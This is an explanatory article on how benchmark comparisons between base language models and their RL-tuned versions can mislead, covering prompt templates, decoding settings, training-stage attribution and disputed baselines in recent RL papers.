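# Comparing RL-tuned and base language models on benchmarks: what goes wrong and how to do it fairly

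## What does a comparison between a base model and its RL-tuned version measure?

A large language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given some text. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Developers first train a model only to predict the next token, using a very large body of text, and this produces a base model. Most then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training now usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. To find out what RL did, researchers commonly give the same benchmark to the model before and after RL and subtract one score from the other. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026)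 describes a benchmark as consisting of inputs, desired outputs and some method for assessing performance.

Researchers base large claims on the difference between the two models' scores. The central question, according to Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, is whether RL gives a model new reasoning ability or mainly improves its selection among things the base model could already do. On transfer, Lyu (2026) notes in *Same Answer, New Box* that researchers credit RL on mathematics with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Researchers also use such comparisons to ask whether RL makes models more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. There is some reason to doubt the numbers. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers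 that reported better reasoning after RL and, as Stoltz and colleagues recount, found that the papers reported much lower scores for the pre-RL models than earlier evaluations had.

### From base model to RL-tuned model

A base model is trained to continue documents, and an answer is only one likely continuation of a question, since questions on web pages are sometimes followed by more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, which would be a fair continuation of a page of writing exercises. Asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four options lettered A to D, as a programming quiz might.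 Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to show this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. The model therefore had some ability to answer it, but a single try could easily miss that.

The same paper set out the training sequence that many later models follow. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to about 13,000 sample requests and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token method used in pretraining. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty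 for moving far from the SFT model's output probabilities.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, which runs unit tests on generated code or compares a final number with the answer key. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this program with a learned judge. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a set of RL runs on open base models, uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Those runs start directly from the base model with no SFT, an arrangement known as zero RL. This makes the before-and-after comparison much cleaner than it is for a commercial assistant that has gone through several training stages.

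RL of either kind learns only from outputs the model produces, so the result depends heavily on the starting model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for writing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time and, after about 40 training steps without progress, learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, RL could also teach outputs that had almost no probability at the start. You therefore can't tell from a higher score alone whether RL made an occasional behavior of the base model reliable or taught one that the base model almost never showed.

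### One question on its way through the harness

A harness is the software that puts benchmark questions to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. Lyu follows one question through a harness, taken from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The question gives the time Anna took to run 100 metres, and the model has to choose her average speed from four options. The correct answer is B, 5 metres per second.

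The harness may wrap the question in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start, and often puts a system message of standing instructions at the top. This is the first point at which the two models may be treated differently. The harness may use a template only for the tuned model, or it may use the same template for both when only the tuned model was trained with it. Lyu sent each question in the template that came with the checkpoint (the saved version of a model). For one of the seven pairs in the study, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero release, the RL-tuned model's template differed from the base model's, so the two received different text. The template alone can change a score substantially. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the competition problems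 of MATH-500, changing the template but not the weights. The model scored 69.0% with the bare question, 50.6% with Qwen's own mathematics template and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek-R1.

The harness may also place solved examples above the question, which is called few-shot prompting (zero-shot means no examples). This suits base models because the examples make the text look like a document in which answers follow questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how much models' outputs resemble one another, used three examples for its base models on the grounds that they answer direct questions unstably. Because the examples also introduce formatting, the study tested them with and without list markers and emphasis. Conventions also differ between benchmarks. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used the same harness throughout, but tested its models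 on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples and no chat formatting, and on science and mathematics tasks with no examples and the chat template. A researcher who uses the first convention for the base model and the second for the tuned one changes the number of examples and the chat formatting as well as the weights.

The harness then generates the output by drawing one token at a time from the model's probabilities. The temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into about 0.94 and 0.06. Near zero, the harness always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens (top-p) and limit the length of the output. These settings, too, often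 differ between the models. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, ranked its two base models last of 17, with 2.5% and 2.7% from human graders, but the base models also had different prompts and output limits from their tuned versions. The gap is probably real, but those scores can't show how much of it is due to training. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave base models a decoding method that branches over several candidate first tokens, gave instruction-tuned models ordinary repeated sampling, and found base models ahead in many settings. They rightly make no causal claim about the tuning.

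Next, a program called the answer extractor searches the text for the final answer, and the harness checks the result against the key and records a 1 or a 0. Lyu's base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the RL-tuned model put the letter B in a typeset box. Both answers are right, but if the extractor reads only boxes, the harness marks the base model's answer wrong. For some multiple-choice tests, the model writes nothing, and the harness instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

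Finally, the harness averages the scores over all questions. If it draws several outputs per question, each question's score is the fraction of outputs that are correct. The average is pass@1, the chance that a single try succeeds, which is ordinary accuracy. A related measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k tries succeeds. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring practice of reporting pass@k for the RL-tuned model while giving the base model far fewer tries, so part of the difference comes only from the extra attempts.

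### Three questions behind one difference

The reported gain is the RL-tuned model's score minus the base model's, as measured with a given harness. Readers tend to treat it as the answer to at least three questions. The first is what will change if a user swaps one model for the other and leaves everything else alone. The second is what each model can do when set up well. The third is what RL achieved that a change needing fewer resources would not have achieved from the same starting model.

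The measured benefit of RL can vary widely with the comparison used. Suppose a base model scores 40% on a mathematics test and its RL-tuned version scores 70%, both with the tuned model's chat template and no examples. With four solved examples and no template, the base model scores 58%, while the tuned model scores 72% with its best prompt. A third model, made by fine-tuning the base model for an hour on a thousand solved problems without any rewards, has a best score of 67%.

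| What is compared | Without RL | With RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings for both | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Best settings for each | 58 | 72 | 14 |
| Best settings, against the cheaply fine-tuned model | 67 | 72 | 5 |

Let A(m, s) be the accuracy of model m under settings s. B is the base model, R is the RL-tuned model, and C is the base model after the change that takes less compute than RL. The first gain is A(R, s) − A(B, s) for one fixed s. The second is the maximum of A(R, s) over all s minus the maximum of A(B, s) over all s. The third replaces B with C. All three figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the 30 would mislead a reader who took it as the amount of mathematics the model learned from RL.

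Ouyang and colleagues had the data for all three in 2022. Their labellers preferred the RLHF model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix in 71%. The prefix came from a contest in which two of the authors each spent an hour looking for a good one. The SFT model, another baseline, ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and the models with RL. A prompt could therefore provide a good part of the advantage over plain GPT-3, and SFT could provide more of it.

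Testing both models with the same settings can still favour one of them, because somebody has to choose those settings. It does leave the evaluator less room to favour a side, and it matches what happens when a company replaces one model with another in a finished product. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base model Olmo-3-7B and a version made by applying RL directly to it ("zero RL"). They used MATH-500, at temperature 0.6 with 32 outputs per problem. With the prompt used in RL training, the base model scored 42.2% and the RL-tuned model 75.0%. With another prompt, they scored 35.2% and 52.8%, so the gain was nearly twice as large with the training prompt. Ouyang and colleagues worried about a similar bias, since their test requests came from people who were already using InstructGPT models. They repeated the test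 on requests that users had written for GPT-3, and the result hardly changed.

"Best settings for each" is the better comparison for claims about ability, since a low score from an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do. But "best" only means the best settings someone found, so the search must put equal effort into both models and must not use the test questions. Wang and colleagues searched for good openings for the base model's reply on 30 training problems. They did not use the answer key, and instead checked which opening made repeated answers agree most. For Olmo-3-7B, they chose a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". With this two-token opening, the unmodified base model scored 77.9% on MATH-500 and the RL-tuned model scored 75.3%, which eliminated the RL-tuned model's gain of almost 33 points. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with only 30 problems, the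 opening raised the base model's score from 12.0% to 23.3%, still below the 35.2% that the RL-tuned model scored without it. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried.

Answering the third question requires an extra model, even if both checkpoints are well prompted. In the Olmo case, Wang and colleagues made one by editing the base model's weights so that it began with the helpful opening more often without prompting, and this produced a similar gain in accuracy. Compared with that control, RL's contribution on MATH-500 looks small. RL can look better against a different control. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) took one pretraining checkpoint and trained copies of it with RL alone, with SFT alone and with SFT followed by RL. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RL alone raised both the single-try score and the share of problems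 solved within 32 tries. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, it preserved the model's scores, while SFT lowered them. What RL adds depends on the alternative it is compared with, so a claim about its effect has to name that alternative.

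## Which stage of training produced the difference?

Companies usually turn a base model into a chat model through several stages of training, only some of which are RL. Comparing the two models measures the combined effect of all the stages.

The rounds follow a fairly regular order, starting with pretraining. Many developers then add mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected material such as worked mathematics problems, and still call the result a base model. SFT comes next. If the example answers come from a stronger model instead of people, the result is a distilled model. Preference training follows, often by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers to the same request, one of them preferred by a judge, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't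 have to write new answers during training, so DPO isn't strictly RL, though papers often mention it together with RLHF. RLVR often comes last.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this whole sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the family branches. The Think model went through SFT, DPO and RL. The Instruct model started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, and then had its own SFT on about 2.2 million examples, its own DPO and its own RL. The RL-Zero models had RL applied directly to the base. Comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of four rounds of training, starting with the SFT designed for Think, while comparing an RL-Zero model with the base measures the effect of RL alone.

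### Scores after each stage

If a developer publishes the checkpoint from the end of every stage, anyone can split up the total difference. Call the base model's accuracy A₀ and the accuracies after the later stages A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, all measured with the same harness settings. Then

Aₙ − A₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + … + (Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁),

and the contribution of RL is only the bracket for the RL stage.

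Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe that the Allen Institute applied to Llama 3.1, is an early example of a release that allows this, with public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The institute's next report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), scored its models stage by stage and credited RLVR with notable improvements at two model sizes. RL doesn't always come out so well. *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small reasoning model, gives these scores on AIME 2026:

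| Checkpoint after | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 81.77 | |
| DPO | 91.25 | +9.48 |
| First RL stage | 88.54 | −2.71 |
| Second RL stage | 86.98 | −1.56 |
| Final SFT | 91.35 | +4.37 |

The final model beats the distilled one by 9.58 points, but the score fell in both RL stages. A reader who knew only those two models' scores and that the recipe included RL could easily credit RL with the gain. On another 2026 test, the two RL stages changed the score by −1.99 and 0.00 points, and the final SFT added 8.62. AIME has few problems, so some of the small drops may be chance. The final SFT may also have worked well partly because of the RL before it. To find out, the developers would have had to train another copy without the RL stages.

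Changes in behavior, too, may come from a stage other than RL. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open release, went through SFT, then RL, then DPO, then a last stage called charter alignment. The models' refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose sharply in the alignment stages, after RL. A study that compared only the base and final models might well have attributed the increase to RL.

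The brackets in the formula only make sense if every score comes from the same test. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release with checkpoints from all the major stages. It reports headline averages of 76.7 for the base model and 73.2 for the final Think model. The two averages cover different sets of benchmarks, so the 3.5-point drop does not measure the effect of post-training.

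### What papers mean by "base"

Many papers use "base model" for whatever checkpoint their own RL started from. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although Qwen's developers had already trained both to follow instructions. RL on the MATH training set raised the 7B model's MATH score from 68.8% to 74.0%. This is reasonable evidence of what one more round of RL adds to a finished assistant, but it can't show what RL does to a model that only predicts text, because earlier training may already have provided much of the gain. The paper's largest gain, 23 points on the healthcare exam HeadQA, needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the starting scores for both model sizes match, to two decimal places, the scores that another table gives for models fine-tuned on the test questions.

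DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model from 2025, was made by applying RL to a distilled model, which had been trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. We can study the effect of RL by comparing DeepScaleR with that distilled model, because the difference between DeepScaleR and the original Qwen base model also includes what the distilled model learned from DeepSeek-R1.

The zero-RL runs in *SimpleRL-Zoo* had no such intermediate stage. The average score on its mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the tests used greedy decoding for the base model and random sampling for the tuned one, so RL was not quite the only difference. Base models also differ from one another. The Qwen2.5 models could follow instructions and check their own work before any RL, which *SimpleRL-Zoo* attributes to the large amount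 of synthetic data in their pretraining. A result on Qwen may therefore not carry over to a model pretrained on little such data.

The published base model also isn't always the tuned model's exact parent. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares how models cooperate at different stages of training, traced the ancestry of 21 checkpoints in seven families. InternLM2 has two public 7B models that could be mistaken for the base. One had additional pretraining, and the SFT model came from the other. SmolLM2's SFT release names a parent with an 8,000-token context, which differs from the published base model that the study tested. When the base isn't the exact parent, the difference in scores includes the effect of some pretraining. The study's "Aligned" checkpoints are DPO models in four of the families and RL models in the other three, so an average over all seven would be a poor estimate of the effect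 of RL.

### text-davinci-002

In 2022, many people attributed the behavior of text-davinci-002 to RLHF, although the model hadn't been trained with it. OpenAI offered the model to customers as one of its InstructGPT models. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described how narrow the model's outputs were, and its original title ended with "due to RLHF". When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal answer every time, and raising the temperature made its answers nonsensical before it made them varied.

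Janus later added a correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, saying that several credible sources had reported that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's odd behavior with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected to the RLHF explanation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) had presented RLHF as the technique behind InstructGPT, but had already noted in a footnote that the versions available to customers used "a similar but slightly different training method".

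OpenAI described that method in a model index it has since taken down. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the relevant entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained using RL with a reward model. Human preferences influenced text-davinci-002, since labellers chose some of its training examples, but it didn't learn from rewards on its own outputs.

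The comparison also used the wrong base model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) explains that text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained on billions of lines of code and ordinary text. The difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 therefore included a change in pretraining data as well as the fine-tuning.

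A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran the test on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. It also used davinci as the base at first, until readers pointed out the mistake. With the original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97, and over several prompts the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. This is weak evidence that RLHF does not cause mode collapse, since the post tried only a few prompts and mostly measured the choice of a single number. One commenter replied that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and that a model can have many choices at each word and still end every story the same way. The outputs that janus recorded were evidence about supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

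### An SFT baseline with bugs

Even when the stages are separated correctly, an error in one of them can distort the comparison. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, re-examined papers that proposed mixed-policy training, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions and from rewards on its own attempts in a single phase. Those papers reported better results than SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT models used for comparison.

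The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch of examples is often too large for a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, calculates how each one should change the weights, and adds up the results before updating the model. DeepSpeed has an option to save memory by doing the update on the computer's main processor. From September 2024, this option used only the first micro-batch's result and dropped the rest without warning. The mixed-policy methods ran on other software, so the bug affected only the models they were compared with.

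The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a training program built partly on DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF averaged the error within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one small batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, both batches count equally, so a token in the first has nine times the influence of a token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, repeating each SFT run with three random seeds. With both bugs, the SFT model averaged 48.3% over six benchmarks. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1%, fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. An implementation in different software reached 53.8%, which is good evidence that the repaired version worked properly.

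On six mathematics benchmarks, the correctly trained SFT model averaged 52.2% and reached 57.0% after RL. The best mixed-policy method, SRFT, averaged 53.2%. The SFT baseline used for SRFT had a different problem, a learning rate that was a tenth of what the other papers used. Better settings for that baseline cut SRFT's lead over plain SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed-policy method.

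These results cast more doubt on the published comparisons than on the methods. SRFT still had the higher average outside mathematics, 62.5% against 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm the exact SFT setup behind two of the five methods. Nobody in this group of papers had tried mixed-policy training on top of a sound SFT model, where it might still help.

In the corrected runs, RL after SFT added an average of 4.8 points for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama. Comparing the final model with the base model would have given a much larger figure. On MATH-500, *SimpleRL-Zoo* measured 13.6% for the Llama base model and 23.0% after RL alone. Limozin and colleagues measured 68.4% after SFT and 78.6% after SFT and RL. The two studies used different training data and harnesses, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but the RL stage contributed about ten of the 65 points between the base model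 and the final one, and most of the rest came from imitating DeepSeek-R1.

The two studies got conflicting results on whether SFT should come before RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that conventional SFT before RL lowered the model's final score, while Limozin and colleagues got their best results by running SFT first. The choice of SFT examples may explain the difference, since Limozin and colleagues used long solutions from a strong reasoning model. Whatever the cause, the points RL adds after one kind of SFT are a poor guide to what it would add after another kind, or without SFT.

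### Checkpoints that outsiders don't have

How well outsiders can separate the effects of each training stage depends on which checkpoints the developer releases. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined six open-weight base models and could follow OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus through every stage of post-training. For Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, it compared only the base model and the final version. That comparison can measure the total effect of post-training but can't isolate the effect of RL.

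Closed models allow even less comparison. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) set out to test whether post-training makes models invent more references, and noted that models available only through a company's interface have no base version to compare with. Comparing a closed chat model with another developer's open base model would change the pretraining data and probably the size, as well as the post-training. OpenAI still lists a base model, *davinci-002*, but it replaces the old GPT-3 base models and its knowledge ends in September 2021, so it can't substitute for the parent of a current model. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002, the correct parent in the 2022 episode, in 2023.

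Outsiders can measure how often a closed model flatters its users or how well it solves competition problems. But without the earlier checkpoints, they can't tell whether RL or the example answers in SFT caused the flattery, or how many of the problems the model could already solve before RL. Even if the company publishes its own before-and-after scores, outsiders can't retest the earlier checkpoint with a different prompt.

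## Was the base model given suitable prompts and settings?

RL adapts a model to its training conditions. During training, the questions follow one template, the software samples answers at a set temperature, and an answer that exceeds the length limit usually gets no reward. Testing both models under these conditions favors the RL-tuned model, because the base model has not been trained under them. Settings that suit the base model poorly can lower its score by tens of points while hardly affecting the tuned model's, which inflates the reported gain by nearly as much.

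### How settings lower a base model's score

A template is supposed to make a base model answer a question instead of continuing the text. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving 500 MATH questions to six base models and having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI chat model, judge whether each output attempted an answer. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with DeepSeek-R1's template, which introduces a conversation with an assistant that reasons before it answers. The Qwen2.5 models did best when given the question alone, without a template, and answered every time, so no single template would have suited all six models.

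Liu and colleagues then measured the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math base models across MATH-500 and four other sets of mathematics problems. They used greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
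| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Bare question | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

People usually try to help a base model by putting solved examples in the prompt, but here the examples helped only on some tests. With them, the models scored higher than with Qwen's template on MATH-500 but lower on average across all five tests. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a bare question is the prompt that most closely matches their pretraining data.

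They also ran RL on the 1.5B model with each of the two templates and with the bare question. Given a suitable set of training questions, all three versions averaged about 40% after training. Compared with the starting averages in the table, RL added about 32 points with DeepSeek-R1's template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with none. Liu and colleagues concluded that a template can destroy ability that RL then rebuilds, and that researchers should be more careful about claiming huge gains from RL. Their results with different training questions support this reading. With Qwen's template, the best final score came from RL on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics.

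A Llama model in the same study may have had a similar problem. Llama-3.2-3B scored 18.4% on MATH-500 after extra pretraining on mathematical text, but 0.6% after further pretraining on questions joined to their answers. RL then raised its score to 50.0%. These runs used DeepSeek-R1's template, so much of the 49-point rise is probably recovery from a mismatch between the model and the template. The scores after RL are safer to compare. They were 38.0% without the question-and-answer pretraining and 50.0% with it, which is fair evidence that this pretraining helped.

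Temperature can also favour the tuned model, because RL tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each with a choice between one good token and one bad one. The base model gives the good token a probability of 0.8, and the tuned model gives it 0.98. At temperature 1, the base model gets all ten steps right about 11% of the time and the tuned model about 82%. At temperature 0.5, the figures are 55% and almost 100%, so the gap shrinks from 71 points to 45. Lowering the temperature does not always help, however. If the bad token is the more likely one, a low temperature makes the mistake almost certain, and a model that always takes the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself.

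A short output limit hurts whichever model needs longer outputs. A base model may reach the limit because it wanders off the question, while RL under a limit teaches a model to finish within it. But many RL-tuned models write much longer answers than their base models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, correct answers averaged 621 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,965 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model made from it by RL. A tight limit would make the gain from RL look too small in that comparison.

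A short token limit is more likely to understate the starting checkpoint's score when that checkpoint is a distilled model that has learned to write long solutions. The 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 22.0% over the five tests with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 41.5% with 8,000. Oat-Zero-1.5B, which Liu and colleagues trained by applying RL to the Qwen2.5-Math base model, averaged 42.1% with 3,000. Its lead over the distilled model therefore shrinks from about 20 points to less than one when the distilled model's limit is raised to 8,000.

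### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025, several papers reported that RL improved mathematical reasoning with very little guidance, or even with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular ones in their 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the score each paper gave for the model before RL with scores published elsewhere, some from Qwen's official releases and others from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). That study, which Prabhu co-wrote, had tested many open models in one harness.

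In most of the seven papers, the starting scores were so far below the published ones that Chandak and colleagues could not tell how much RL had improved the model. In quite a few, the RL-tuned model scored lower than the published figure for the model it started from. They concluded that ordinary changes could have achieved as much as the training had, without changing the weights. These changes, none of which requires a clever prompt, were the recommended temperature, the same output limit for both models, a few solved examples, the right answer format and a better answer extractor.

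Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarised the fault that the essay alleged in each paper:

| Training signal | Alleged fault in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Random or wrong labels | Score far below other measurements |
| The model's confidence in its reasoning | Unsuitable answer format on GSM8K |
| A single training problem | Poor temperature; base and tuned models tested differently |
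| The model's own certainty, in place of correct answers | No solved examples; unsuitable format |
| Probability of the reference answer | Temperature of 0, against the advice in Qwen3's documentation |
| Low entropy (probability concentrated on few outputs) | Temperature too low |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Low score, perhaps from temperature or prompt |

Most of these diagnoses are guesses about evaluations that Chandak and colleagues did not run. For example, the paper that trained on a single problem reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low starting score to a low temperature, such as 0.1. But Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and got scores from 21.2% to 61.8% from the same base model by changing the prompt. Their 33.0% with Qwen's template is close to the 36.0% starting score, so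 the prompt is a more likely cause than the temperature. Whatever the cause, starting from 61.8% would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to about 12.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was not fully fair, because Qwen's official figures come from prompts with solved examples, while some of the RL-tuned models answered without any. They argued that if RL is meant to improve reasoning, it should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. That is reasonable for judging whether RL was worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much RL changed the model, because the tuned model might also have done better with examples.

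### 49% or 64% on MATH-500

The clearest case is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper on random and wrong labels, which tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the system prompt that Qwen's developers supply and no further instructions. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. RL with correct rewards added 28.8 points according to the abstract that Chandak and colleagues quoted, or 29.1 according to a later version, bringing the score to about 78%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same base model at 64.3%. Relative to that score, the gain is about 14 points, about half of what the paper claimed. The gain from random rewards, which may depend on the model having seen the test, would fall from 21.4 points to 6.5.

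One reader of the essay objected to this kind of subtraction because the 64.3% and the 78% came from different harnesses. A better harness might add 15 points to every model. The tuned model would then have scored about 93%, and the gain would be as large as before. Ruling this out would require testing the base model and the tuned models from these papers in the same harness, and the essay didn't include such a test. The reader also thought 49% was believable, since Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for this model with four solved examples in the prompt.

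Chandak and his co-authors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, while MATH-500 contains only 500 of its problems. Two other papers had measured the base model at about 64% on MATH-500, in line with Hochlehnert and colleagues. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that retesting every model would be best, but as far as they knew, the seven papers hadn't released their tuned weights. They said their main point was that a higher score after RL is not enough to show better reasoning if different settings can also raise accuracy. The reader had at first taken the essay to mean that the papers' results were probably wrong, but now concluded, fairly, that it showed the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions.

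*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that wrote the disputed paper, compares prompts within one harness. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the question raised the base model's MATH-500 score to roughly 69%, 19.4 points higher than with Qwen's default prompt. The score was also higher than with the prompts from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Harsh grading by the harness therefore can't explain the low starting score. Qwen's default prompt suits this base model poorly, even though Qwen's developers wrote it.

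A more sensible instruction, "Let's solve this using Python", also helped, adding 15.0 points for the 7B model and 24.2 for the 1.5B model. Shao and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that the 7B model is more accurate when it writes code. Before RL, about 65% of its answers contained Python code, which it could not run, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. RL increased the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, strengthening a habit that a user could also bring out with one sentence. The model may use code mostly on problems that are easier for it, so these figures alone don't prove that code improves accuracy, but the effect of the Python instruction makes it likely.

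Shao and colleagues say that their findings about RL hold across several prompts, although the starting score varies greatly between them. This is consistent with everything above, because RL can improve the model from many starting points while the size of the improvement can still depend heavily on the prompt.

### Testing both models in one harness

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested base and RL-tuned models in the same evaluation software, LightEval, with settings optimized for each method, though they did not test the models from *Spurious Rewards*. On MATH-500, averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%. The version from *SimpleRL-Zoo* scored 76.9%, and Oat-Zero-7B, trained by Liu and colleagues, scored 79.4%. RL therefore added 12.6 and 15.1 points, which are substantial gains but only about half of the 29 points in *Spurious Rewards*.

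Both studies measured the same six models on MATH-500, so their scores can also be used to test whether a better harness raises all models' scores equally. Liu and colleagues' figures for the two base models were obtained with Qwen's template.

| Model | Liu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 33.0 | 51.7 | +18.7 |
| Oat-Zero-1.5B | 74.2 | 73.5 | −0.7 |
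| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 74.2 | 74.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 50.6 | 64.3 | +13.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 80.0 | 79.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.9 | −0.7 |

With the better settings, the base models' scores rose by 14 and 19 points, while none of the tuned models' scores changed by as much as one point. The tuned models from *Spurious Rewards* might behave differently, but they started from the same base model and there is no obvious reason to expect it. The team's page now links to released models, so anyone with the hardware can test them.

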